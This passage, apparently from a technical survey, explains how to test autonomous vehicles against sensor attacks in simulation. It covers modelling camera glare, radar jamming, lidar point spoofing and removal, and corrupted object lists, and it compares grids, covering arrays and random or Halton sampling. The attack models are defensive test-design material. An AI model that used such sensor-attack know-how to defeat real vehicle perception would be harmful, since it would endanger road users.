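Tests from a model also depend on the modeller's assumptions. Kirk and colleagues' model included Uptane's defence of checking the expiry time, so it produced no tests for an attack that sends the car an old update. A real implementation might lack that check, so they removed it from a copy of the model and got two more tests, for a total of 25. A sweep over sensor attacks avoids this problem as long as the tester doesn't remove settings that a model predicts to be harmless.

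Other work from Coventry University has focused on software and updates. Heneghan, Shaikh and colleagues (2019), in *Enabling security checking of automotive ECUs with formal CSP models*, translated a control unit's code into a form that FDR can check. They described the work as early-stage. *Systematic threat assessment and security testing of automotive over-the-air updates* (2021), a thesis, also generated tests from attack trees. Many of its experiments found Uptane secure, but some suggested that the reference implementation was vulnerable to eavesdropping and to attacks that block legitimate updates.

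### Unit tests, small values and configuration files

Programmers have simpler tools for running one test with many inputs. In a *parameterised unit test*, the programmer writes a test function with arguments and supplies the values separately. Pytest, a common testing tool for Python, runs every combination if each argument has its own list, which gives a product. For a sum, the tester can pass Pytest a finished list such as `cameras`. Pytest reports a pass or fail for each combination, so a sweep can use it almost unchanged.

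Some tools for parameterised unit tests generate the input values automatically by analysing which inputs reach each branch of the code. This is probably impractical for a driving simulation, where a game engine and a neural network process the input to produce the result.

SmallCheck, a library for the programming language Haskell, builds the list of test values from the type. It tests a property for every value up to a chosen depth. For integers, a depth of 3 covers −3 to 3. If a programmer adds an alternative to the attack type and describes how to enumerate it, every test that uses the type includes that alternative.

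The approach relies on the observation that many programming errors appear with small inputs, but this does not apply to physical quantities. A jammer 3 metres away is not a simpler case than one 37 metres away, so the tester would have to replace the default integers with a list of distances. Enumerating by depth makes more sense for attacks with several steps. With the camera's 20 attack values, there are 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 sequences of one, two or three steps.

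Security researchers often use configuration files instead. In *Attack Data Generation Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*, Lauinger, Finkenzeller and colleagues describe a system from the Technical University of Munich that stores the data source, the attack and the method of checking the result in one configuration. The system groups attacks by whether they inject, modify or remove data, with parameters such as frequency, duration and range of values. Users can save and rerun configurations. In one example with the CARLA simulator, the attack shifted the car's satellite position by a constant amount once a second, and the car left its planned path.

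The researchers couldn't use the same parameters for every data source, so they divided configurations into three types: driving simulations, network traffic and existing datasets. For existing images, for example, the user sets the percentage to blur or black out. The three types effectively form a sum type, though the researchers don't call it that. The attack groups are less clearly separated, because the researchers give "add offset" as an example of injection but describe the shifted satellite position as a modification. A sweep over alternatives that overlap like this would run the same attack twice and count its failures twice.

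A configuration file records a single run well, but it is a poor way to define thousands of runs. Lauinger and colleagues say their work does not explore the space of possible attacks. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* uses a single file for lidar attacks, false satellite positions and false messages between vehicles, which need different fields. Unless a program checks the file, someone could give a jammer an occlusion level. A tester can get the benefits of both datatypes and files by defining the types in code and having the loop write a file for each setting.

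### Choosing the values

Someone still has to choose the jammer distances of 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 metres. This step, called *discretisation*, replaces a continuous range with a finite list, and it can change the outcome of a sweep more than the choice of tool does.

Equal steps suit quantities such as angles and delays. For brightness and signal power, which can vary by a factor of thousands, they waste most of the tests. Suppose that the strongest jammer is 10,000 times as powerful as the weakest. Five equally spaced values would be roughly 1, 2,500, 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000, and nothing would test the range between 1 and 2,500. Logarithmic steps multiply by a constant factor instead and give 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. For *n* values from *a* to *b*, the formula is

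*x*ᵢ = *a* (*b*/*a*)^(*i*/(*n* − 1)), with *i* from 0 to *n* − 1.

The decibel scale turns such factors into equal steps, since every 10 dB multiplies the power by ten. The five strengths are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB, as in the Python program. At 0 dB the jammer is still on, at the weakest strength on the list, so a tester who uses zero for "no attack" would lose the control runs. The records also have to include the reference level, because another tester can't work out the jammer's power from "20 dB" without it.

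In a simple model, received power falls with the square of the distance, so moving the jammer from 10 to 20 metres away lowers the received power by 6 dB, while moving it from 50 to 60 metres lowers the power by only 1.6 dB. Starting distances of 10, 14, 20, 28, 40 and 57 metres would give steps of about 3 dB each. Equal steps in metres are better if the main question is whether the pedestrian is already in view when the car reaches the jammer.

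The lowest and highest values in each list come from the assumptions about the attacker. Running these first is useful because if the car already crashes with the weakest jammer, the boundary between safe and unsafe lies below the list. Values on either side of a limit in the software are also worth including. If a radar takes a measurement every 50 milliseconds, jamming for 45 milliseconds can remove at most one detection, while jamming for 55 milliseconds can remove two, which matters if the tracker needs two detections in a row.

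Some field values are valid separately but not together. If a tracker requires M detections in N periods, M cannot exceed N, so when both range from 1 to 12, only 78 of the 144 pairs make sense. An FDR datatype cannot exclude the other pairs because, according to the FDR manual, every type must be "rectangular", meaning that it must contain all combinations of its fields' values. The manual's example of a type that breaks this rule is a colour whose three components must add up to less than 30.

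The tester can exclude pairs that aren't permitted by adding a condition to the loop, or by making each permitted pair a single value, as the Python program does with "2 of 2" and "9 of 12". Sometimes choosing different fields removes the problem. For example, an attack's end time must come after its start time, but its start time and duration can vary independently.

The risk of missing a failure between two listed values depends on the step size. A list with step *s* always hits a failure region within its range that is at least *s* wide. For a narrower region of width *w* that could be anywhere in the range, the chance of hitting it is *w*/*s*. If a car crashes only within a 4-metre stretch of starting distances, a list in steps of 10 metres has a 40% chance of finding the failure.

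When a failure depends on several parameters, the chance of finding it is the product of the chances for each parameter. If the same car also crashes only within a 4 dB band of jammer strengths, and the tested strengths are 10 dB apart, the chance of finding the failure drops to 16%. A third parameter with the same proportions would reduce it to 6.4%.

The camera in the example has this problem. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 30 metres away takes up about 1 degree of the camera's view. A patch of glare 5 degrees wide overlaps her only if its centre is within 3 degrees of hers, so the glare's bearing must fall in a 6-degree range at that moment. If the listed bearings are 30 degrees apart, the chance that one of them falls in that range is 20%.

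Steps of 5 degrees from −30 to 30 would guarantee one for any pedestrian in that range, but they need 13 bearings instead of three. This raises the camera settings from 80 to 280 and the settings for both sensors from 14,880 to 52,080. In the flat table, the same change would add more than 140,000 rows, because each new bearing would also combine with every occlusion level.

Robustness values, or margins, measure how narrowly a run passes, and can sometimes show that the gap between two tested distances is safe. If two neighbouring distances are *s* metres apart and have margins *r*₁ and *r*₂, and the margin changes by at most *L* per metre, then the margin between them cannot fall below (*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *Ls*)/2. With margins of 1.4 and 0.9, a step of 10 metres and *L* = 0.2, this bound is 0.15, so there is no failure in the gap. However, *L* is hard to know, because one lost detection can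 delay the tracker's confirmation by a whole sensing period, which makes the margin jump instead of changing gradually.

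## Building the attacks into the simulator

An *attack model* is the code that implements a setting such as `Jamming(20, 30)` by changing what the simulated car receives. The tester has to choose an *injection point*, the place in the simulation where the attack model acts. It can change the scene before the sensor measures it, the data the sensor produces, or the list of objects that the perception software passes to the planner.

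### Three injection points

| Injection point | What the run tests | What it skips | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | sensor model, perception, planning and control | effects that the sensor model leaves out | building the objects and lights, and rendering every frame |
| Sensor data | perception, planning and control | the sensor's own response to the attack | writing code for geometry, movement and hidden surfaces |
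| Object list | planning and control | whether any attack could cause the error | little computing, but the errors need justifying |

Attacks that change the physical surroundings are best built into the simulated scene. Shimizu and colleagues' attack scenarios include an adversarial patch, a pattern that makes the camera software miss a pedestrian. If the tester puts the patch on a surface in the simulated street, the rendering engine calculates its size, angle and lighting in each frame, and hides it when a car passes in front. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) describes a test that changed the scene without involving an attacker. It varied the colours of five vehicles and of a jaywalking pedestrian's shirt and trousers, with five colours for each, and ran an object-detection neural network on the rendered images.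 Those seven choices alone allow 5⁷ = 78,125 combinations, and each needs its own rendered drive.

A radar jammer is harder to put in the scene. Simulated radars usually calculate distances and speeds directly from the positions of objects, so they have no receiver to jam. The tester has to change the radar's output instead.

Changing the data also lets one attack model represent several attacks. In *Simutack*, Finkenzeller, Mathur and colleagues point out that a navigation unit can receive the same wrong position whether the attacker deceived the satellite receiver or altered the message on its way through the car. They therefore group attacks by the type of data (a single number, a vector or something more complex, such as an image) and, much as Lauinger and colleagues do, by the attack's effect on it. However, the tester has to keep the sensors consistent. Changing only the lidar data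 is suitable for simulating interference with the lidar, but a real object in the road, such as a cardboard box, would also appear in the camera and radar data, so the tester has to change all three.

*SoK*, a 2022 survey of attacks on the AI in driving systems, describes two gaps that explain much of the table. The first is between what an attacker can physically do, such as attach a sticker, and the pixel changes that reach the AI. The second is between an AI error and a crash, since not every error does harm. A tester who changes the object list skips the first gap on purpose, while one who changes sensor data can skip it by accident if they allow pixel changes that no sticker or lamp could produce.

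Some systems have no object list. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested one such system, a network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The tool intercepted each image on its way from the CARLA server to the network, altered it according to a fault model, and passed it on. It could also corrupt the commands on their way back, delay them for a number of frames, or add noise to the network's internal weights.

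The results were preliminary, and the paper does not state the number of runs. The share of completed trips and the number of traffic violations per kilometre both varied more with altered sensor data. Violations also rose significantly when the tool delayed the commands. The longest delay Jha and colleagues mention is 30 frames, or two seconds at their simulator's 15 frames per second. A car at 25 km/h covers 14 metres in that time, so the rise is not surprising.

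### Cameras

An attack on a camera can add light, cover part of the view or add noise. For added light, a simple model of one pixel is

*y* = min(255, *k*(*s* + *a*) + *n*)

Here *s* is the light from the scene, *a* is the attacker's light, *k* is the exposure and *n* is noise. A pixel can't hold a value above 255, so the camera records anything brighter as 255, which engineers call *clipping*.

In an invented example, a pedestrian has a brightness of 60 and the background has a brightness of 100, with *k* = 1 and no noise. Added light of 100 raises the two values to 160 and 200, and the difference of 40 remains. Added light of 200 would raise them to 260 and 300, but both clip to 255, so the pedestrian disappears.

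Now suppose that the camera has automatic exposure, which responds by halving *k*. The values become 130 and 150, so the pedestrian is visible again with half the original contrast. The new exposure also applies to the rest of the image, so a second pedestrian outside the glare, who also had 60 against 100, now has 30 against 50. The attack therefore makes both pedestrians harder to detect, whereas with fixed exposure it hides only the first. A tester who paints glare onto a finished image will never reproduce the effect on the second pedestrian, because the camera model sets the exposure before the tester adds the glare.

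*Modeling Cameras for Autonomous Vehicle and Robot Simulation* (Elmquist and Negrut, 2021) reports that automatic exposure in real cameras also lags by a few frames because of how the camera's image processor handles them. At 30 frames per second, a three-frame lag lasts 0.1 seconds, during which the car travels 0.7 metres at 25 km/h. The distance is small, but a tracker that needs several detections in a row may have to start again.

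Glare also does harm before anything clips. Elmquist and Negrut give a standard formula for the variance of a pixel's noise:

*σ*² = *K*²*σ*_d² + *σ*_q² + *K*(*μ* − *μ*_dark)

*K* is the sensor's gain, *σ*_d is the noise from reading the sensor, *σ*_q is the rounding error, *μ* is the pixel's average value and *μ*_dark is its average value in darkness. The last term grows with the light. With invented values of *K* = 1, *σ*_d = 3 and *μ*_dark = 0, a background of 100 has noise of about 10.4, and adding light of 100 raises the noise to 14.5. A contrast of 40 between the pedestrian and the background then falls from 3.8 to 2.8 times the noise, though neither pixel reaches the maximum of 255.

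A few lines of Python are enough to put the steps in the right order:

```python
import numpy as np

def camera_frame(scene, added, exposure, mode, rng):
    light = exposure * (scene + added)
    noise = rng.normal(0, np.sqrt(9 + light))
    image = np.clip(light + noise, 0, 255)
    if mode == "automatic":
        exposure *= 100 / max(image.mean(), 1)
    return image, exposure
```

The function adds the attacker's light before it applies exposure, noise and clipping. It then returns the exposure for the next frame, chosen to bring the average brightness towards 100, so the simulated camera reacts one frame late. The camera model is still crude because the formula describes only the raw data. A real image processor then smooths, sharpens and compresses the data, which spreads the noise into larger grains. Manufacturers usually keep these steps secret, so a tester may have to estimate them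 from sample images.

For a partly covered lens, the tester can mix the scene with an image of the dirt:

*y* = (1 − *α*)*s* + *αc*

The opacity *α* runs from 0 for a clean spot to 1 for a fully covered one, and *c* is the brightness of the dirt. Ceccarelli and Secci, in *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, overlaid images in a similar way to imitate cracks, dirt, rain, ice and condensation. They studied accidental failures, testing six object detectors on 130 configurations. The detectors tolerated most of the dirt and scratches but not large changes in brightness, and the results for overlays depended heavily on which image of ice or raindrops was used.

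They then drove a car through the CARLA simulator 150 times with a clean camera and 150 times with each of 17 of the failures. The 2,700 runs came to about 80 hours of simulated driving. The clean runs had four collisions. Some runs with a completely black image still succeeded on straight roads, because the car drove ahead and met nothing. A tester who used only such roads might think a blinding attack was fairly harmless.

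Ceccarelli and Secci left lens flare out of the driving runs, partly because it depends on the position of the sun and the movement of the car. An overlay that stays in the same place can simulate dirt on the lens, but flare from a light beside the road has to move as the car does. On still images, lens flare was one of the more damaging failures. It reduced the average precision (a standard detection score) of all four single-camera detectors, from 87% to 60% for the least affected and from 89% to 57% for the most affected.

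Finkenzeller and colleagues handle this movement with projection geometry. In the simplest camera model, a light *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears *fX*/*Z* pixels from the centre of the image, where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With *f* = 1,000, a light three metres to the side appears 100 pixels from the centre when it is 30 metres ahead and 200 pixels when it is 15 metres ahead. The patch of glare also doubles in width. The tester should also compare *Z* with the simulator's depth data, so that the glare disappears when a parked van blocks the light.

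The Simutack framework takes data from the CARLA simulator, applies the attack and returns the driving commands to the simulator in a closed loop. In the camera test, white pixels covered a speed-limit sign, the software failed to read it, and the car continued at its higher speed. In the other two tests, a car that lost its satellite position missed a bend and hit a wall, and a falsified radio message led the last of three connected vehicles into a roadblock. These demonstrations compare an attacked drive with a normal one, but they don't show how strong an attack has to be to cause a failure.

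The white pixels would also cause problems in a sweep because they represent the final effect of too much light, regardless of how the camera responds. If a tester used them with the invented car's fixed and automatic exposure modes, the glare would look the same in both, and the sweep would wrongly suggest that exposure mode makes no difference. To compare sensor configurations, the tester has to simulate the attack and the camera's response together.

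### Radar

A radar detects an object if its echo is strong enough compared with everything else that the receiver picks up. A basic attack model therefore calculates a signal-to-interference ratio,

*S* / (*J* + *N*)

where *S* is the power of the echo, *J* is the power of the jamming at the receiver and *N* is the radar's own noise. The ratio falls as *J* rises, and the model deletes the detection when the ratio drops below a threshold. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the object's distance, because the wave spreads out on the way there and again on the way back. The jamming travels only one way and weakens with the square of the jammer's distance, so the program has to recalculate both as the car moves.

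In another invented example, the echo from a pedestrian 20 metres away is 30 dB above the noise, and the radar needs a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 dB to detect her. It can then detect her up to the following distance.

| Jamming power at the radar | Detection distance |
|---|---|
| None | 53 m |
| Equal to the noise | 45 m |
| 10 times the noise | 29 m |
| 100 times the noise | 17 m |

Quadrupling the transmit power would multiply all these distances by about 1.4, the fourth root of four. The effect of a given jammer strength therefore depends on the radar, so a tester could not look it up once and reuse it for every radar. A fuller model would include the antenna's direction and any processing that suppresses interference, both of which belong to the sensor configuration.

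A single threshold also makes detection all or nothing, whereas a real radar near its limit detects an object in some periods and misses it in others. This difference can affect whether the tracker confirms an object. Suppose that jamming removes half of the detections, independently in each period. Over 12 periods, a tracker that needs two detections in a row has a 91% chance of confirming the pedestrian, while one that needs nine detections in 12 has a 7% chance.

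The slow tracker, however, does better against false detections. If an attack produces a false detection in the same place in 10% of the periods, again independently, the quick tracker has a 10% chance of accepting the false object within 12 periods, while the slow one has a chance of less than one in a million. A sweep with only one of the two attacks would therefore favour the design that is more vulnerable to the other.

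The tester gets these results only if the attack changes the detections before they reach the tracker. If the attack model instead deletes the pedestrian from the list of confirmed objects, both trackers score the same.

### Lidar

Attacks on lidar remove points from the cloud or add false ones. It is difficult to do this without creating a cloud that the sensor could never have produced. A lidar measures in a fixed set of directions, so a distant object can only have a few points. With 0.1358 degrees between neighbouring directions, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers about 14 columns of points at 15 metres and seven at 30 metres. A false pedestrian has to lose points with distance in the same way. It also can't be visible through a wall, and the points from the street behind it have to be removed.

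In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) built these rules into a large benchmark. They cut the lidar points of labelled vehicles out of recorded drives in the Waymo Open Dataset and replayed them elsewhere as false points, adjusted for the new distance. They represented the sensor as a grid of 2,651 horizontal directions by 64 beams. The program compares each false point with the real surfaces in the same grid cell and discards it if it lies behind all of them. If the false point is in front, it stays and normally hides whatever is behind it.

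To remove a vehicle, the program chooses a sector of the view centred on the vehicle and deletes 90% to 100% of the points in it, depending on the sector's width. The attack fails altogether in some frames, with a probability that depends on the vehicle's distance. The deletion rates and failure probabilities come from another group's measurements with real equipment.

The benchmark has 12 versions of each of 195 drives, which are about 20 seconds long, and more than 460,000 point clouds in all. Six versions add a false vehicle whose number of points falls in one of three ranges. The false vehicle either keeps its position relative to the car or stays in one place on the road. The other six versions remove points from sectors 10 to 60 degrees wide. The attack switches on and off every 32 frames, or about 3.2 seconds.

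Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors and found that those with better scores on clean data tended to miss fewer vehicles under removal attacks but detect false vehicles more often. With the most points and a false vehicle fixed to the road, the attack succeeded 54% of the time against MSF-8f, a strong detector that combines eight frames, and 32% of the time against CenterPoint, an older single-frame detector with the lowest clean score. In the widest removal sector, CenterPoint missed the target 77% of the time, and PTT, which had the best clean score, missed it 50% of the time.

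By contrast, the radar tracker with the longer memory was better than the other at rejecting false objects. The difference is probably because these detectors rely mostly on the newest frame, so an old frame without the false vehicle does little to protect them. When the benchmark removed points using a 40-degree sector, a four-frame version of CenterPoint missed the target about 47% of the time after one attacked frame and 90% after four. The rate fell to about 15% as soon as one clean frame arrived, although three of the four frames were still attacked.

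The researchers also attribute the weakness to a common training method that copies objects from one point cloud and pastes them into another. They added a memory module to one detector to test whether memory could explain the weakness. The module helped against removal attacks, but attacks that added false vehicles succeeded about 3 percentage points more often on average, even though each attack in this test affected only one frame. This result suggests, but does not prove, that the training method is responsible.

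The benchmark makes its false vehicles by copying recorded points into a new scene, much as the training method does. Detectors trained this way may therefore accept these false vehicles more readily than the less perfect ones a real attack would produce. The researchers say that tests with real equipment still have to confirm their rankings. Because the drives are recordings, the benchmark can't show whether a car would have braked.

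### The object list

The simplest attack model deletes, adds or moves a vehicle in the list that the planner receives. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, did this for a car that had to cross a one-way street while five vehicles with right of way approached. They call any false content in the list a "hallucination", regardless of its cause, and tested six types.

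The program took the true positions from the simulator, removed vehicles the car could not have detected from where it was, added ordinary sensor error, and then added the hallucination. It simulated no images or point clouds, and a laptop with 8 GB of memory was enough for all 18,356 valid runs. Of these, 8,695 had no hallucination module, and 9,661 covered 200 combinations of type, configuration, probability and persistence.

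With the module on, the odds of a collision were about three times as high as without it. The types differed considerably:

| Change to the object list | Odds of a collision, compared with no module |
|---|---|
| A vehicle is missing | 5.2 times |
| A whole region is missing | 4.9 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong angle | 2.5 times |
| A false vehicle appears | 2.2 times |
| The information arrives late | 1.8 times |
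| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) |

The effects depended on the crossing. An angular error of 25 degrees to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while errors to the left had no significant effect. A delay of about 0.6 seconds tripled the odds, but one of about 0.3 seconds had no significant effect. A missing or false vehicle made the odds six times as high when it involved the first vehicle in the row, but reduced them to a quarter of normal when it involved the third.

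Results like these show which errors the planner can't cope with, but not whether an attacker could cause a 25-degree error to the right or make only the first vehicle disappear. A sensible approach is to search for dangerous errors in the object list, where runs take little compute, and then simulate attacks on the sensor data or the scene to find out whether any attack within the assumed limits produces those errors. Errors that the planner handles safely in one scenario should still be included in some later tests, because left and right may be reversed at a different junction.

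### Checking an attack model

A programming mistake in the attack model can look like a weakness in the car. The easiest check is to run the model with the attack's strength set to zero and compare the result with the control run. With the same seed, the sensor data should be identical. If they differ, the tester should repeat the control run and compare the two control runs, since the simulator may produce different data each time.

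Zero here means no power at all, not 0 dB. If the attack model draws random numbers from the generator that controls the traffic, it changes the behaviour of later pedestrians even when it leaves the sensor data unchanged. Using a separate generator for the attack avoids this.

The hallucination experiment shows why the check is worthwhile. Besides collisions, Nascimento and colleagues measured the smallest distance between the car and the nearest crossing vehicle. The average was 8.62 metres without the module. It fell by 1.62 metres when the probability of a hallucination was 1%, and by only 1.77 metres when it was 50%.

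The results for "permanent" hallucinations are even harder to explain. A single random draw at the start of each of these runs determined whether it had a hallucination. The researchers used five probabilities averaging 18%, so roughly 82% of these runs had none. Yet the average distance across all these runs was 1.73 metres below normal. Even if every run with a hallucination had ended at a distance of zero, the average would have fallen by only 18% of the normal 8.62 metres, or about 1.6 metres.

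So the runs without a hallucination must have differed from the control runs too. The module's running time might explain the difference, because the control loop ran in real time, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm or rule this out. A batch of runs with the module on and the hallucination probability set to zero would have revealed the problem. The collision results look more reliable, because at probabilities of 1% and 5% the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from normal.

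The next check is whether the effect changes with strength as physics predicts. This check works best on the sensor data, where the predictions are simple. Jamming power at the radar should fall with the square of the distance. Halving the distance to a light should double the width of the glare. A false lidar object at twice the distance should have about a quarter of the points, since it covers half as many columns and half as many rows.

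Crash counts are a poor way to check an attack model, because a stronger attack can cause fewer crashes even when the model is correct. For instance, a jammer might hide a pedestrian so early that the car never swerves. In the hallucination experiment, missing regions 40, 50 and 60 degrees wide multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.4, 6.1 and 5.3 respectively. The slight drop from 50 to 60 degrees may be chance, because the margins of error for those two widths overlap widely.

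A tester also has to know which parameter measures strength. In the ATLAS benchmark, wider removal sectors look as though they should be more effective, but CenterPoint missed every target with a 20-degree sector and only 77% with a 60-degree one. The reason is that the wider attack removes a smaller share of the points. Sorted by that share, the results make sense:

| Share of points removed | Sector width | Targets missed by CenterPoint |
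|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50° and 60° | 77% |
| 97% | 10° | 90% |
| 98% | 40° | 95% |
| 99% | 30° | 96% |
| 100% | 20° | 100% |

The detector could evidently find many of the vehicles from the remaining tenth of the points. A model that deleted every point in the sector would therefore have made the widest attack look far too strong.

A model can pass both checks and still be unrealistic, so the tester should also compare its output with published recordings of real attacks. Useful quantities to compare include the share of frames affected, the number of points added or removed at each distance, and the brightness and size of the glare. Finkenzeller and colleagues explain that this is difficult because there is no agreed measure of similarity and suitable recordings may not exist. They instead fed their data to a simulated autopilot, which then drove wrongly. This shows that the altered data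 can cause driving errors, but random data might do so as well. They also argue that their data are trustworthy because the CARLA simulator is well established, but that is a reason to trust the original images, not the white pixels added afterwards.

Where recordings exist, the tester should keep some back to test the model. The ATLAS benchmark takes its removal rates from measurements, so agreement with them would show only that someone had copied the numbers correctly. It would be fairer to set the model's parameters using recordings from some distances, then predict how many points the attack removes at the others.

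## Choosing which combinations to run

The simplest plan is the *full grid*, which runs every combination of the listed values. With *k* values for each of *d* parameters, it takes *k*ᵈ runs. With five values each, three parameters need 125 runs and ten parameters need nearly ten million. The invented car's 14,880 settings, at 30 seconds per run, would take one computer more than five days for each scenario.

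### When a full grid is worth running

A grid is still the best choice when there are only two or three parameters and the tester wants a map of the failure region. The jamming table of Shimizu and colleagues was one such map. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues made a larger one in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025), for a car that follows or overtakes another vehicle on a straight road. They varied driving conditions rather than attacks, using 11 values each for the speeds of both vehicles and the gap between them. Of the 1,331 runs, 108 failed, in two separate groups. In 56 runs the car left the road, and in 52 the planning software found no valid path at the start. A tester who stopped at the first failure would have found only one of the two problems.

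The researchers then added wind, road friction and the car's position in its lane. Testing eleven values of each of the six parameters would have taken 1.77 million runs. They cut this to 19,800, partly by trying only five values of each speed. If evenly spaced, these values are 5 metres per second apart, compared with 2 in the first grid. As parameters are added, a grid small enough to run soon becomes too coarse to show where a boundary lies.

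Sometimes the tester can assume that moving the jammer closer never reduces the danger. *Bisection* can then find the boundary between crashes and safe runs with far fewer runs than a grid. For one jammer strength, the program runs the nearest and farthest distances, then the midpoint, and keeps the half that has a crash at one end and a safe run at the other. Six halvings narrow a range of 50 metres to less than one. Five strengths take 5 × 8 = 40 runs, while a grid in one-metre steps takes 5 × 51 = 255. The assumption needs spot checks, since an early attack can sometimes prevent a dangerous swerve.

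### Covering arrays

Many failures occur whenever just two or three parameters take particular values, whatever the values of the others. A *covering array* of strength *t* is a set of tests that includes, for any *t* parameters, every combination of their values at least once.

For example, a full grid of ten parameters with four values each has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so an array of strength 2 has to include 45 × 16 = 720 value pairs. Each test sets all ten parameters and so includes 45 of these pairs, which means the tester needs at least 720 / 45 = 16 tests.

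Sixteen tests are too few to cover every pair of values for ten parameters with four values each. Each pair would have to appear exactly once, so no two tests could agree on more than one parameter. Each of the first test's ten values would have to appear in three other tests, and no test could be counted twice. That requires 30 other tests, but there are only 15. The same count shows that 16 tests can cover at most five such parameters. For ten, a program that constructs covering arrays will typically return a few dozen tests, a tiny fraction of the roughly one million possible combinations.

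A smaller array can be built by hand. Suppose a jammer has three strengths, three starting distances and three start times, and the radar has three transmit powers. The full grid has 81 settings. The array has nine, one for each combination of strength and distance. The values of each parameter are numbered 0, 1 and 2. In each setting, the number for transmit power is the remainder when the sum of the numbers for strength and distance is divided by 3. The number for start time is calculated the same way, but with the distance counted twice.

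| Test | Strength | Distance | Transmit power | Jamming starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 dB | 10 m | low | 0 s |
| 2 | 0 dB | 30 m | medium | 2 s |
| 3 | 0 dB | 50 m | high | 1 s |
| 4 | 20 dB | 10 m | medium | 1 s |
| 5 | 20 dB | 30 m | high | 0 s |
| 6 | 20 dB | 50 m | low | 2 s |
| 7 | 40 dB | 10 m | high | 2 s |
| 8 | 40 dB | 30 m | low | 1 s |
| 9 | 40 dB | 50 m | medium | 0 s |

Any two columns contain all nine pairs of their values, but the nine tests contain only 36 of the 108 possible three-way combinations. An array of strength 3 needs 27 tests to include them all. The table omits the setting most likely to blind the radar, which combines the strongest jammer, the shortest distance and the lowest transmit power. Test 7 has the strongest jammer at the shortest distance, but the radar transmits at its highest power. A tester who already suspects that a setting is dangerous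 should add it as an extra test.

The array also never tries a distance of 20 metres, because 20 is not on the list. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a partial remedy, in which each listed value stands for an interval and the program draws a number from it at random. The draw is often weighted by how common the numbers are in real traffic. For attacks, a uniform draw is probably better, since an attacker doesn't choose values by how common they are.

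A run can also include a pair from the array without providing any evidence about that pair's effect. If a 40 dB jammer at 10 metres always causes a crash, test 7 provides no evidence about the effect of combining high transmit power with a late start.

*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* cites studies in which combinations of two to four inputs (*t* = 2 to 4) were enough to find more than 90% of software failures. Jamming may well require a larger *t*, because whether a jammed radar detects a pedestrian depends on at least four quantities: the jammer's strength, the jammer's distance, the radar's transmit power and the pedestrian's distance.

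The datatypes also affect the number of tests. If the invented car's camera attack is one parameter with 20 values and its radar attack is another with 31, an array of strength 2 needs at least 20 × 31 = 620 tests, of which only 50 would attack at most one sensor. If the assumed attacker can interfere with only one sensor at a time, the tester should make the attack a single parameter with 50 values: 1 for no attack, 19 for camera attacks and 30 for radar attacks. The configuration parameter with the most values, transmit power, has three, so 50 × 3 = 150 tests are enough to combine every attack with every value of every configuration parameter.

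Coverage is also useful for judging runs chosen in some other way. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests measuring how many input combinations a set of tests includes, because the usual measure, the share of program code executed, doesn't apply to many AI components. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores driving simulations by a weighted average of how many single categories and how many pairs of categories they include.

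### Random and evenly spread samples

Random sampling draws each parameter from its range, independently for every run, so it needs no lists of values. If failures fill 2% of the space, 150 runs hit at least one with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance of finding a failure takes 3/*p* runs when failures fill a share *p* of the space, so a share of 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs.

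The number of parameters doesn't appear in this formula, which is the main advantage of random sampling over a grid. But adding parameters tends to lower *p*, because the shares for the separate parameters multiply. A failure that requires each of six parameters to lie within a particular 40% of its range fills 0.4% of the space, and 150 random runs have a 46% chance of finding it.

Random tests also cover pairs quite well. In the example with ten parameters, 50 random tests would include about 96% of the 720 value pairs on average, and 150 would include all of them with at least 95% probability. Majumdar, Mathur and colleagues (2019) use a similar argument to justify random sampling of parameters with a few discrete values in *Paracosm*, a tool for writing parameterised driving tests.

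For continuous parameters, they prefer more evenly spread points, because random ones form clumps and leave gaps. They measure the gaps by *dispersion*, the volume of the largest box in the parameter space that contains no test, where the box's sides are parallel to the axes and the whole space has volume 1. A *Halton sequence* keeps dispersion low. For the first parameter, the program writes the run's number in binary, then puts the digits in reverse order after a binary point, so run 6, or 110, becomes 0.011, which is 3/8. The second parameter uses base 3, the third base 5, and later parameters use the next primes. With strengths from 0 to 40 dB and distances from 10 to 60 metres, the first three runs would be 20 dB at 27 metres, 10 dB at 43 metres and 30 dB at 16 metres.

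Majumdar and colleagues tried this on a scenario in which a pedestrian runs into the road in front of a car driven by a neural network trained on 403 samples. They varied the pedestrian's speed and the car's distance when she started running, which are again driving conditions rather than attack settings. After 100 runs, the dispersion was 0.092 for random sampling and 0.041 for the Halton sequence, so any box-shaped failure region larger than 4.1% of the space would have contained at least one of the Halton runs. A 10 × 10 grid would do worse than either method. It tries only ten values of each parameter, while the others try a hundred, and this leaves an empty strip with a volume of about 0.11 between neighbouring columns.

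The Halton sequence's practical gain was smaller than the dispersion suggests. Random sampling found 7 failures and the Halton sequence found 10, a difference that could easily be chance. A random sample of 100 would also have a more than 98% probability of hitting any particular region that covers 4.1% of the parameter space. The basic Halton sequence also gets worse with many parameters. The ninth and tenth parameters use bases 23 and 29, so each rises in small equal steps over the first 22 runs, and those runs never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. Versions that shuffle the digits reduce this problem.

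### Using earlier results to choose the next run

The methods so far choose settings without using any results. An *adaptive search* uses a score from each run to choose the settings for the next. A natural score is the robustness value *r*, which falls as a run gets closer to failing.

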